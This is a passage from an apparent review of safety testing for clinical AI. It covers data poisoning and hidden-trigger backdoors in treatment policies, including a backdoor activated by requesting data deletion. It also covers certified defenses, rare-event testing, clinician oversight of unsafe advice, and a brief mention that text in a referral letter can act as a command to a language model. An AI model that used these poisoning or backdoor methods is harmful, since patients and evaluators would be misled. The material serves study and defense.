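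Whether ordinary faults will produce the same errors as an attack depends largely on the number of inputs. A dosing policy that relies on one glucose sensor can fail in only two directions, too high or too low, so a faulty sensor will sooner or later produce the error an attacker would have chosen. Attacking such a policy is a quick way to find out which sensor faults are dangerous. An X-ray has so many pixels that random noise almost never produces the most harmful pattern. Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that image compression and differences between scanners change pixels by about as much as an attack does, so clinical systems may already be in danger. Their audit doesn't show this, because it tested only changes chosen to cause errors. Running the same 150 images through ordinary compression would have been a simple way to check.

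## Tampering with the data used for training and evaluation

An attacker who can't reach a policy's inputs at the bedside may still be able to change the records used to train or evaluate it. This is called data poisoning, and it can have three targets. Suppose a policy decides when to start a vasopressor. An attacker could alter past records so that training produces a policy that starts the drug too late for everyone. They could plant a backdoor, which leaves the policy working normally until a patient's record contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Or they could leave the policy alone and alter the records that testers use to estimate its value, so that a hospital adopts a bad policy or rejects a good one.

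### Who can change the records

Researchers who build treatment policies usually rely on records that other people collected. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone who can alter a dataset and publish it could be the attacker. Strangers can study a public clinical dataset in detail and release a "cleaned" copy for others to use, even though they can't edit the original.

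Training on data from several hospitals gives more people direct access to that data. Hospitals supplied an average of 5% of the records each in the 20-hospital stroke registry that Rhee used, and 20% each in the five-hospital training set for OVISS, the vasopressin study. Most of the published attacks below alter between 1% and 10% of the data, an amount that someone at a single hospital could alter. Medical language models are probably even more exposed to tampering, because much of their training text comes from the open web.

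### Poisoning the estimate of a policy's value

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, were the first to study attacks on a wide range of off-policy estimators. They wrote the attacker's problem as an optimisation with two levels:

maximise over Δ: v(θ′, X + Δ) − v(θ, X)

subject to: θ′ minimises L(·, X + Δ); ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every record i; at most αn of the n records change

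X is the table of recorded patient states, and Δ is the table of changes, with δᵢ the change to record i. The estimator first fits some parameters θ by minimising a loss L, then uses them to calculate the policy's value v. The outer level is the attacker looking for the changes that move the estimate furthest. The inner level is the honest analyst, who will refit the parameters to whatever data arrive. (To lower the estimate, the attacker reverses the sign.)

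Solving this exactly is hopeless, since there are already 75 million ways to choose 5 records out of 100, and each would require a new fit. Lobo and colleagues therefore used influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that approximates how much the estimate would move if one record changed slightly:

Iᵢ = ∂v/∂xᵢ + (∂v/∂θ)(∂θ/∂xᵢ)

The first term is the record's direct effect on the estimate, and the second is its effect through the fitted parameters. For small changes, the total error is roughly the sum of Iᵢ · δᵢ over the altered records. If one record has an influence of 4 per unit and another 0.1, moving each by half a unit shifts the estimate by 2 and 0.05 respectively. The attacker ranks the records by influence and uses the budget on those at the top. Because this is an approximation, the best possible attack would do at least as much damage.

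The team tested five estimators in five simulators, two of them medical. The table gives the error in the estimated value, as a percentage of the original estimate, for four of the simulators. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Estimator | HIV | Cancer | Gridworld | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 343–441 | 0.9–1.0 | 95–98 | under 0.1 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 140–893 | 3.4–3.7 | 26–27 | under 0.1 |
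| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.4–2.4 | 9–11 | 97–98 | 98–100 |
| Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling | 0.1–0.2 | 0.5–0.6 | 0 | 47–99 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0–0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 100 |

In the paper's headline result, corrupting 3% to 5% of observed states in the HIV simulator produced an error above 340% for Bellman residual minimisation, a method closely related to fitted Q-evaluation. The attack lowered the estimate, so a policy worth 100 would appear to be worth about −240. The paper is inconsistent about how many records the attack changed in the runs summarised in the table, but a separate run at 5% gave an error of 334%, which supports that result.

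Weighted importance sampling and its consistent per-decision variant were usually the most robust. Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because both divide by the total weight, which limits how much any one record counts. A weighted average of patients' outcomes also stays within the range of outcomes in the data. Ordinary per-decision importance sampling has no such limit, and its error reached billions of per cent in the fifth simulator, Cartpole. Bellman residual minimisation is fragile because it builds the value of each state from the values of later states, so errors accumulate. The doubly robust estimator can go wrong through either its model or its weights.

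Weighted importance sampling is not a safe default for hospitals. It failed completely in Mountain Car, and an estimate that tampering barely changes can still be badly wrong, as it was for some policies in Hargrave and colleagues' simulator. Lobo and colleagues' simulated records also came from a behaviour policy that mostly agreed with the policy under evaluation, which is rarely true in a hospital.

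The "small" changes in this study may not be small either. They were limited to half the typical distance between two recorded states, measured as the sum of the differences across all variables, and the attack can apply the full amount to one variable. If the six variables in the HIV simulator vary about equally, one of them could move by three times its usual difference between two recorded states.

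Standard anomaly detectors were poor at finding altered records. In the attack on the doubly robust estimator, one detector, an isolation forest, flagged 47% of the altered HIV records but also 16% of the genuine ones. If 5% of records were altered, about 87% of those it flagged would be genuine. In the attack on per-decision importance sampling, it flagged 17% of the altered records and 17% of the genuine ones, no better than chance.

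### Using influence scores to audit an estimate

An honest auditor can use the same idea to find which patients an estimate depends on. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) define a record's influence as the change in the estimate when that record is removed, divided by the estimate. They flag any record with an influence above 5% for a clinician to inspect.

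The team tested the method on real intensive-care data from 346 patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever treatment clinicians had most often given in the 50 most similar cases. Of 6,863 recorded steps, the method flagged only six. One of these, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable pressure, and judged the reading to be a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. Another flagged step seemed to have a wrong timestamp, with fluids recorded one step too late. After the team corrected each error and repeated the estimate, the method no longer flagged that step.

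Nobody had tampered with these data, but if a single bad reading can account for 29% of an estimate, an attacker may need very few changes to distort the result. The same audit could expose those changes.

The audit is weaker against a careful attacker. It can miss ten similar altered records because it removes only one at a time, leaving the other nine in place. It also works best when a few records have far more influence than the rest. In Lobo and colleagues' HIV and cancer simulators, altering randomly chosen records in the most harmful direction did almost as much damage as altering the most influential ones. The records probably all had similar influence, so the audit would not give an auditor a short list to check.

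Removing influential records automatically would be a bad idea, because a record also tends to have high influence when few others resemble it, as is the case for many genuine patients with rare conditions. Gottesman and colleagues leave the decision to a clinician, who can have the record corrected, remove it, or declare the estimate unreliable.

### Poisoned policies and hidden triggers

The first attacks targeted the policy itself. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) showed that an attacker could make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice by changing only the recorded rewards. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cut performance by 90% with small changes to 1% of the data. Their attack erases rare sequences of decisions, so the policy never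 learns what to do in those situations. This is worrying for medicine, where records of rare cases are already scarce and a few more missing ones would look like an ordinary gap.

A backdoor is harder to find than general poor performance, which a good test should reveal, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Gong and colleagues published the first backdoor study for offline reinforcement learning in 2022. They altered 10% of the data in three simulated robot tasks and one driving task, adding records that pair the trigger with a bad action and a high reward. Without the trigger, policies trained on these data lost only 3.4% of their normal performance on average. When the trigger appeared 5% of the time, performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task, and further training on clean data barely helped.

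Later work made these attacks cheaper and harder to notice:

- Kalra (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, extended them to policies that simply imitate recorded decisions and use no rewards at all.
- Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, reduced the budget to 5% by concentrating on the records that teach the policy most. Their trigger is a value within the normal range that conflicts with related variables. A check on each variable separately would miss it, though a check on whether the variables fit together might not.
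- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, hid a backdoor behind a second batch of records that cancels its effect. The attacker later asks the data's owner to delete that batch, as privacy law may allow, and the backdoor becomes active. The concealment was imperfect. In one configuration, the trigger already lowered performance by 26% before any deletion.

These backdoor studies are far from clinical practice, as they mostly used simulated robots. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* that researchers have studied such attacks mainly in simulation. Their own test used a real wheeled robot, on which an attacker has much less control over what the policy observes than in simulation. In a hospital, the attacker would also need to get the trigger into a patient's record at the right moment, and a doctor might overrule the resulting dose.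 The studies show that the learning algorithms offer little protection, but give only weak evidence of how often an attack on a real treatment policy would succeed.

### Guarantees against corrupted records

Since detection is unreliable, some researchers try to limit the damage that any set of bad records can do. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method that gives a computable guarantee for offline reinforcement learning. It splits the patients (recorded games, in the paper's tests) into groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on each action. The group a record joins depends only on that record, so adding or removing one record can affect only one vote.

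Suppose 38 of 50 policies vote to start a vasopressor and 12 vote to wait. An attacker who controls 12 of the 38 can change the vote to 26 against 24, which still favors starting the drug. Controlling a thirteenth would produce a tie. The decision is therefore safe against 12 added or removed records, or 6 altered ones, because altering a record counts as removing it and adding another.

The guarantees are small. With 50 groups, the method tolerated on average about 17 corrupted games out of 121,892 in the Atari game Freeway, and about 2 out of 209,049 in Breakout. Even a unanimous vote of 50 can't protect against more than 25 corrupted games, however large the dataset. Compared with one policy trained on all the data, the simple vote lowered the average score from 12.0 to about 11 in Freeway and from 98 to 60 in Breakout, although Breakout scores varied so much between runs that the second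 gap is uncertain. One version of the method took 79 seconds to play a game of Freeway, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

Splitting the training data would probably be a bigger drawback in medicine, which has fewer records. Dividing the AI Clinician's 17,083 training admissions into 50 groups would leave about 340 in each. In Hargrave and colleagues' simulator, an algorithm needed 2,048 patients to beat standard care. Groups of that size would allow only eight policies, and a unanimous vote of eight protects against three or four bad records. The guarantee is also only that tampering would not have changed the decision, which may have been wrong anyway.

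Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy instead. This technique adds random noise during training so that no small set of records can affect the result much. It gives a lower limit on the poisoned policy's value:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − bδ)

Here ε and δ measure how much the corrupted records can change the outcome of training, and b is the highest possible reward. If δ is negligible, ε must be at most 0.69 to keep at least half the value.

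In Freeway, Liu and colleagues guarantee at least half the original performance with 7.17% of the games corrupted, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate the improvement because the datasets differ in size. Liu and colleagues used only 976 games, so 7.17% is 70 games, while 0.008% of COPA's much larger dataset is about 10. A sevenfold improvement is still good, but the noise lowered the normal score from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9. Guaranteeing half the performance is also too weak for medicine, since a sepsis policy that normally saves 90 patients in 100 could save as few as 45 and still meet the guarantee.

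### Practical checks

For now, simpler checks are likely to do more good than formal guarantees. The most basic is provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. A digital fingerprint of each file, taken at the hospital that produced it, lets a tester detect later alterations, though not false entries made before the fingerprint was taken. Provenance also affects the deletion attack. Wang and colleagues note that the attack fails if the data's owner can delete a contributor's records only all at once, because that also removes the harmful ones. Testers should repeat their evaluation after any deletion that leads to retraining.

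Testers can also remove the most influential records, singly and in groups, and estimate the policy's value again. If the policy's advantage disappears when they drop 20 patients out of 10,000, they should read those 20 charts before doing anything else. Comparing several estimators may also help, because Lobo and colleagues designed each attack for one estimator, and an attack that distorts one estimator's result might barely change another's. They did not test whether this disagreement would reveal the attack.

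When the data come from several hospitals, the most useful way to test how much a policy's estimated value depends on particular records is to leave out one whole hospital at a time. Suppose the estimate stays between 58 and 62 whichever of 19 hospitals is left out, but falls to 45 without the twentieth. The case for the policy then depends on that one site. Tampering could explain this, though differences in patients or recording habits are more likely, and the hospital should find the cause before anyone uses the policy. This check won't catch someone who alters the data after the hospitals have pooled them, so testers also need to compare a sample of the pooled records with the originals.

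## Rare and hazardous cases

A policy can make dangerous decisions without anyone tampering with it, and if they are rare, they hardly change its average performance. Suppose a sepsis policy would have a value of 62 on the ±100 scale, but for every 1,000 patients treated, a flaw in it kills one who would otherwise have survived. Each of these deaths changes an outcome from +100 to −100, so the flaw lowers the policy's value by 0.2, to 61.8. In a hospital network that treats 50,000 patients with sepsis a year, the flaw would kill 50 of them, but estimates from past records are rarely precise enough to detect such a small drop in value.

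### What a clean test allows

Testers can instead count failures directly. If a policy fails in a share p of decisions, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests without a failure, this gives 0.1%, so the policy could still fail up to 1,000 times per million decisions.

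The shortcut 3/n is known as the rule of three. Drug regulators use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no trial patient had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Smaller tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns safety tests of language models, calculates that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing a test of 313 cases without a failure.

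The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but decisions about the same patient are not. At 18 decisions per stay, 3,000 decisions come from about 167 patients. If the policy either always fails or never fails for a given patient, the tester effectively has 167 tests, and the bound rises to 1.8%.

Measuring a small failure rate takes far more tests than bounding it. If a policy fails at rate p, an estimate from n runs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(np). *SCARCE* (2026) points out that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% therefore takes about 10 million runs. Few hospitals could supply that many cases, so testers need ways to search for failures instead of waiting for them.

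### Expert hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, a team of clinicians and engineers works out how a system could hurt a patient. One method, failure modes and effects analysis, goes through the workflow step by step. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* explains that the team scores each possible failure on how likely it is, how easily staff would notice it and how severe the result would be if they didn't. Other methods start from the harm and work backwards. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* describes two: fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of errors that could lead to the harm, and system-theoretic process analysis, which examines the flow of commands and feedback.

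*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) analysed a published reinforcement-learning policy this way. It concentrated on one major hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm (*ICU-Sepsis*, 2024). *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and Lawton, 2020) had pointed out that such policies are prone to sudden changes because they consider only the patient's current state. A patient on a high dose might improve slightly and move into a state where the policy recommends no vasopressor. A doctor would reduce the dose gradually, but the policy doesn't take the previous dose into account. The 2021 study redesigned the policy to reduce this hazard and presented the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated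 use.

Experts can also identify hazards that the data cannot reveal. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) notes that electronic records miss some of the fluid a patient loses. The AI Clinician might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient who already has too much, which any doctor at the bedside could see.

Testers can also draw hazards from past accidents. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou and Ren, 2022) presents a simulator that reproduces faults from recalls and adverse events reported to the FDA. This helps teams test for faults they might not imagine, but it covers only faults that have already occurred.

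### The AI Clinician's four hazard scenarios

The original AI Clinician had no fixed rules to stop it from recommending obviously dangerous doses, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). In their 2022 safety study, Festor and colleagues defined four hazard scenarios, two of underdosing (A and C) and two of overdosing (B and D). They counted how often clinicians and the policy chose the hazardous action across 984,269 recorded decision points.

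| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous action | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians chose the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose (above 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 mmHg, central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
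| D | Mean arterial pressure at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose (above 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

Clinicians chose a hazardous action in 21,489 decisions (2.2%). The four counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than this total, perhaps because some decisions fit two scenarios. The original policy chose hazardous actions 20,079 times, about 7% less often than clinicians. The difference was statistically significant in every scenario except C.

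The team then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician in the records had taken one of the hazardous actions. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy's behaviour. The retrained policy chose a hazardous action 18,929 times, 12% less often than clinicians did, and recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than before.

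The improvement was modest, and the retrained policy still chose a hazardous action about once in every 52 decisions. A fixed rule that blocked the four combinations would have prevented every hazardous choice, but it would also have blocked the action for the few patients who need it. The penalty probably achieved so little because one state can include both a patient at 54 mmHg and another at 65 mmHg, and both get the same doses.

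The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, which Festor and colleagues consider a small loss in exchange for more safety. They also note that some drop was expected because the retrained policy's estimate includes the penalties. The drop therefore doesn't measure lives lost. Ignoring discounting, one penalty for roughly every three patients would produce it even if survival stayed the same. Scoring both policies on survival alone would have shown whether estimated survival fell, but Festor and colleagues don't report that comparison.

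The values are also hard to believe. On the original ±100 scale, a value of 99.5 would mean that only one patient in 400 dies, and the clinicians' estimated value of 0 would mean that half die. Habli and colleagues put 90-day mortality among such patients at around 20%, which would give a value of about 60. The counts of hazardous actions are much better evidence because they don't require estimating outcomes.

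But the counts depend on thresholds, and doctors don't agree on a cut-off for low or high blood pressure. The team repeated the comparison across a range of cut-offs and got similar results. Some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. Central venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid status, and the team used it only because the records contained nothing better.

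Missing context is a more serious problem. In scenario A, clinicians took the "hazardous" action more than half the time, which suggests the label is often wrong. The team trained a separate model to predict these decisions and found them more common in patients with low lactate and less organ failure. Doctors may well have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise doing fairly well. The records probably also included some dying patients for whom doctors had decided against further treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. If so, the penalty partly taught the policy to avoid reasonable decisions.

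The study also tested the policy only in states that patients had reached under clinicians' care. Suppose blood pressure is very low at 3% of decision points, and the policy leaves it untreated at half of them. The hazard rate is then 1.5%. If the policy's earlier doses made very low pressure twice as common, the hazard rate in use would be 3%, even though the policy behaves the same in each state. Detecting this increase would require a simulator or a trial.

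Finally, the team tested the retrained policy on the same four scenarios they had penalised, using the training data. The result therefore provides little evidence about other hazards, such as giving large volumes of fluid to patients with heart failure. None of the four scenarios includes the previous dose, so the tests also couldn't detect the sudden dose changes that worried Jia's team.

### Searching for the most likely failure

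Experts can list only the hazards they think of. Adaptive stress testing automates the search. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method and apply it to prototype software that prevents aircraft collisions. A reinforcement-learning adversary controls the random events in a simulator, called disturbances, and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure:

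maximise ∏ₜ p(xₜ|sₜ), subject to the final state being a failure

At each step t, the adversary receives a reward of log p(xₜ|sₜ), where xₜ is the disturbance and p(xₜ|sₜ) is its probability in state sₜ, so less likely disturbances earn less reward. The adversary gets a bonus if the run ends in failure. Otherwise, it gets a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, such as how far glucose stayed above the danger level. The adversary can use this distance to identify safe runs that came close to failure.

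An invented example with an insulin pump shows why probability matters. A severe sensor fault occurs on 1 night in 1,000 and causes dangerously low glucose. A combination of three ordinary problems has the same effect: an overestimated dinner, evening exercise and a slightly high sensor reading. If each occurs on 1 night in 5, independently of the others, all three coincide on 1 night in 125. The log probabilities are −6.9 for the sensor fault and −4.8 for the combination, so the adversary should choose the combination. An adversary rewarded only for harm, like the one in the prostate cancer study, would gain no extra reward by doing so.

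Some failures are unavoidable, and an adversary easily finds them. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find such cases and to rediscover the same type of failure. They found a wider range of failures by building domain knowledge into the search. Lee's team instead proposed running two systems side by side and looking for cases where only the new one fails. This would be especially useful in intensive care, where many patients die whatever treatment they receive. Using usual care as the second system would direct the search to patients whom the policy harms.

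In healthcare, *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) applies a related idea to a system that monitors patients through body sensors. The test program simulates different types of patients and adjusts its choices based on the system's responses. It found several previously unknown failures, and its advantage over a non-adaptive version was largest when it focused on patients in critical condition.

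These searches don't give the total failure rate, because the path they find may be only one of many ways to fail.

### Reweighted sampling of rare events

To estimate the total rate, testers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling again, but here the weights compare how often a situation occurs in reality and in the test:

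p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{failure in run i}

N is the number of runs, p₀ is the real distribution of situations, q is the distribution the tester simulates, and the last term is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose low glucose at night occurs only after a type of evening that happens once in 1,000 nights. A thousand ordinary runs would include about one such evening. The tester instead simulates this type of evening in half of the 1,000 runs, and 400 of those runs end in low glucose. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 400 × 0.002/1,000, or 8 in 10,000 nights.

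It is hard to choose the sampling distribution q without knowing in advance which situations are dangerous. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to do this in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated 1,000 nights, found the 1% with the lowest glucose, shifted q towards nights like those, and repeated. Each night combined an evening meal, a period of fasting and small variations in 61 physiological parameters. They tested one virtual child, one adolescent and one adult, with 100,000 final runs for each.

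The method found 2 to 10 times as many low-glucose episodes as ordinary sampling and reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 2 to 4. This reduction is equivalent to having 2 to 4 times as many runs, which is useful but less than the roughly tenfold saving claimed in the abstract.

A bigger concern is that the sampler focused on one cause, overeating. If low glucose also has another cause that q makes very rare, most tests will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. A low estimate from this method is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high estimate is of danger. The result also depends on p₀, which the team based partly on an American diet survey. If real patients skip dinner more often than people in the survey did, the estimated rate will be wrong however many nights the tester simulates.

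Subset simulation splits a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If glucose falls below a first level on 1 night in 10, and below each of four lower levels on 1 in 10 of the nights it fell below the previous one, it falls below the lowest level with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The tester only has to estimate five probabilities of 0.1, and each stage after the first uses runs that start where the previous stage ended. *SCARCE* calls choosing these levels the bottleneck of the classical method, because an expert has to design them.

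### Testing by subgroup

A failure that is rare overall may be common in one group of patients. If a policy passes 3,000 tests and 60 of them involve pregnant patients, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/60 for that group, so the policy could still fail for 1 in 20 pregnant patients. Lowering the bound to 0.1% in each of ten groups would take 3,000 tests without a failure per group, or 30,000 in total. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* (Carey, McInerney and colleagues, 2022) concerns a policy for treating sepsis in maternity patients.

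Even very large datasets contain few patients in some groups. In the AI Clinician study, only 661 of the 984,269 decision points met the conditions for scenario C. If a policy chose the hazardous action at all 661, those errors would make up 0.07% of all decisions.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a policy works equally well in 20 separate groups, and the tester checks each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to do worse. Testers should therefore choose the groups in advance, for medical reasons, and repeat any surprising result on new data. Group size matters in simulators too. O'Kelly's team found that low glucose was rarest in the virtual child, but they used one virtual patient per age group, so the result provides almost no evidence about children in general.

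### Whether doctors catch unsafe advice

A hazardous recommendation harms a patient only if someone acts on it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) breaks the expected harm from failures into three factors: the chance of a failure, the chance that it gets past the safeguards, and the severity of the harm if it does. When a policy only gives advice, the doctor is usually the main safeguard.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose fluid and vasopressor doses, saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that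 was about to carry out the recommendation. The recommendation was safe in 152 of the 228 trials and unsafe in the other 76.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where physicians didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The abstract counts these cases as rejections, which is generous. Physicians had asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation, so some of the requests probably had nothing to do with the unsafe advice. Counting them as rejections also assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error.

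In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, to test the effect of pressure from a colleague. Two junior physicians who had stopped the unsafe recommendation then agreed to accept it.

Explanations of the advice did not seem to help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704 for safe recommendations), but almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out that they also looked somewhat more at the explanations.

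If these rates and those from the 2022 study both held in practice, 19 in 1,000 recommendations would be hazardous, doctors would stop 83% of them, and about 3 in 1,000 would get through. Doctors would also stop about 284 of the 981 safe recommendations, so roughly 95% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. However, they could catch far fewer hazardous recommendations in practice, because a third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, and doctors who rarely see an unsafe one may be less alert. The doctors in the simulation also had no time pressure and no other patients to look after.

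Most importantly, the unsafe recommendations were conspicuously wrong. The researchers wrote them as extreme under- or overdoses rather than taking them from a real AI, and specialist clinicians checked that the scenarios were credible. The researchers acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped. A simple dose limit could also catch many such errors, so a doctor's judgement adds least in these cases.

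Subtle errors would be much harder to notice because doctors disagree about the right dose. The 19 physicians in the eye-tracking analysis first chose fluid rates that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour, so a recommendation that was wrong by 200 ml an hour would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

Evidence from diagnosis also suggests that doctors miss many less obvious errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The registry entry on MedPath describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant. The physicians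 who received them scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

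These diagnostic tasks had right answers that a careful doctor could find. Sepsis dosing often has no agreed answer, so doctors would probably catch even fewer subtle errors there. A useful follow-up to the simulation study would vary the size of the dosing error, from slight to extreme, and measure how large it must be before most doctors stop it.

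## Testing language models that advise or act in patient care

A dose limit can catch an extreme recommendation from the AI Clinician because the recommendation is a number, but no such limit applies to a language model's written advice, such as "see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if your breathing gets worse". A language model's inputs are just as hard to bound. A tester can shift a glucose reading by up to 10 mg/dL and search every value in that range, but a patient can describe chest pain in countless ways, and there is no obvious measure of how much two descriptions differ.

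Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. They also receive instructions and data as one stream of text, which means a sentence in a referral letter can act as a command.

Most tests therefore use matched pairs. The tester writes a case, changes one thing that should not affect the right answer, and compares the two replies. If the model has to answer with a letter, software can score it. If it answers in prose, somebody has to decide what it recommended, and that is usually a second language model, called a judge. To validate the judge, clinicians label a sample of replies without seeing its labels, and the tester calculates Cohen's kappa:

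κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the judge and the clinician agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each calls 90% of replies safe and they agree on 90% of all replies, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so κ is only 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

### Misleading details, patient descriptors and missing information

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 30 medical scenarios (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The team ran each version under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was a misleading remark (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious) and whether there was a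 barrier to care (such as limited insurance). The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the correct levels, with a kappa of 0.90 for their agreement.

In cases where two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a misleading remark and 3.3% without one. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, a slim majority that the abstract describes as most shifts, and some of the remarks were false alarms. Nearly all the shifted recommendations stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

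Race and sex had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment. The data are compatible with a rate of under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

Leaving out the objective findings lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 54.6%, mostly because the tool sent people with mild illnesses to a doctor. Some of these referrals were sensible. For a sore throat with a negative strep test, the tool always recommended staying at home. Without the test result, it usually recommended a visit, often to check for strep. Removing information can change the right answer, so testers need to set the correct level of care separately for each version of a case.

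The worst failure involved a 27-year-old man who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The tool showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which should not have mattered.

In the study's best-known result, the tool under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). Those responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the testers chose.

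### Rewording the case and changing the answer format

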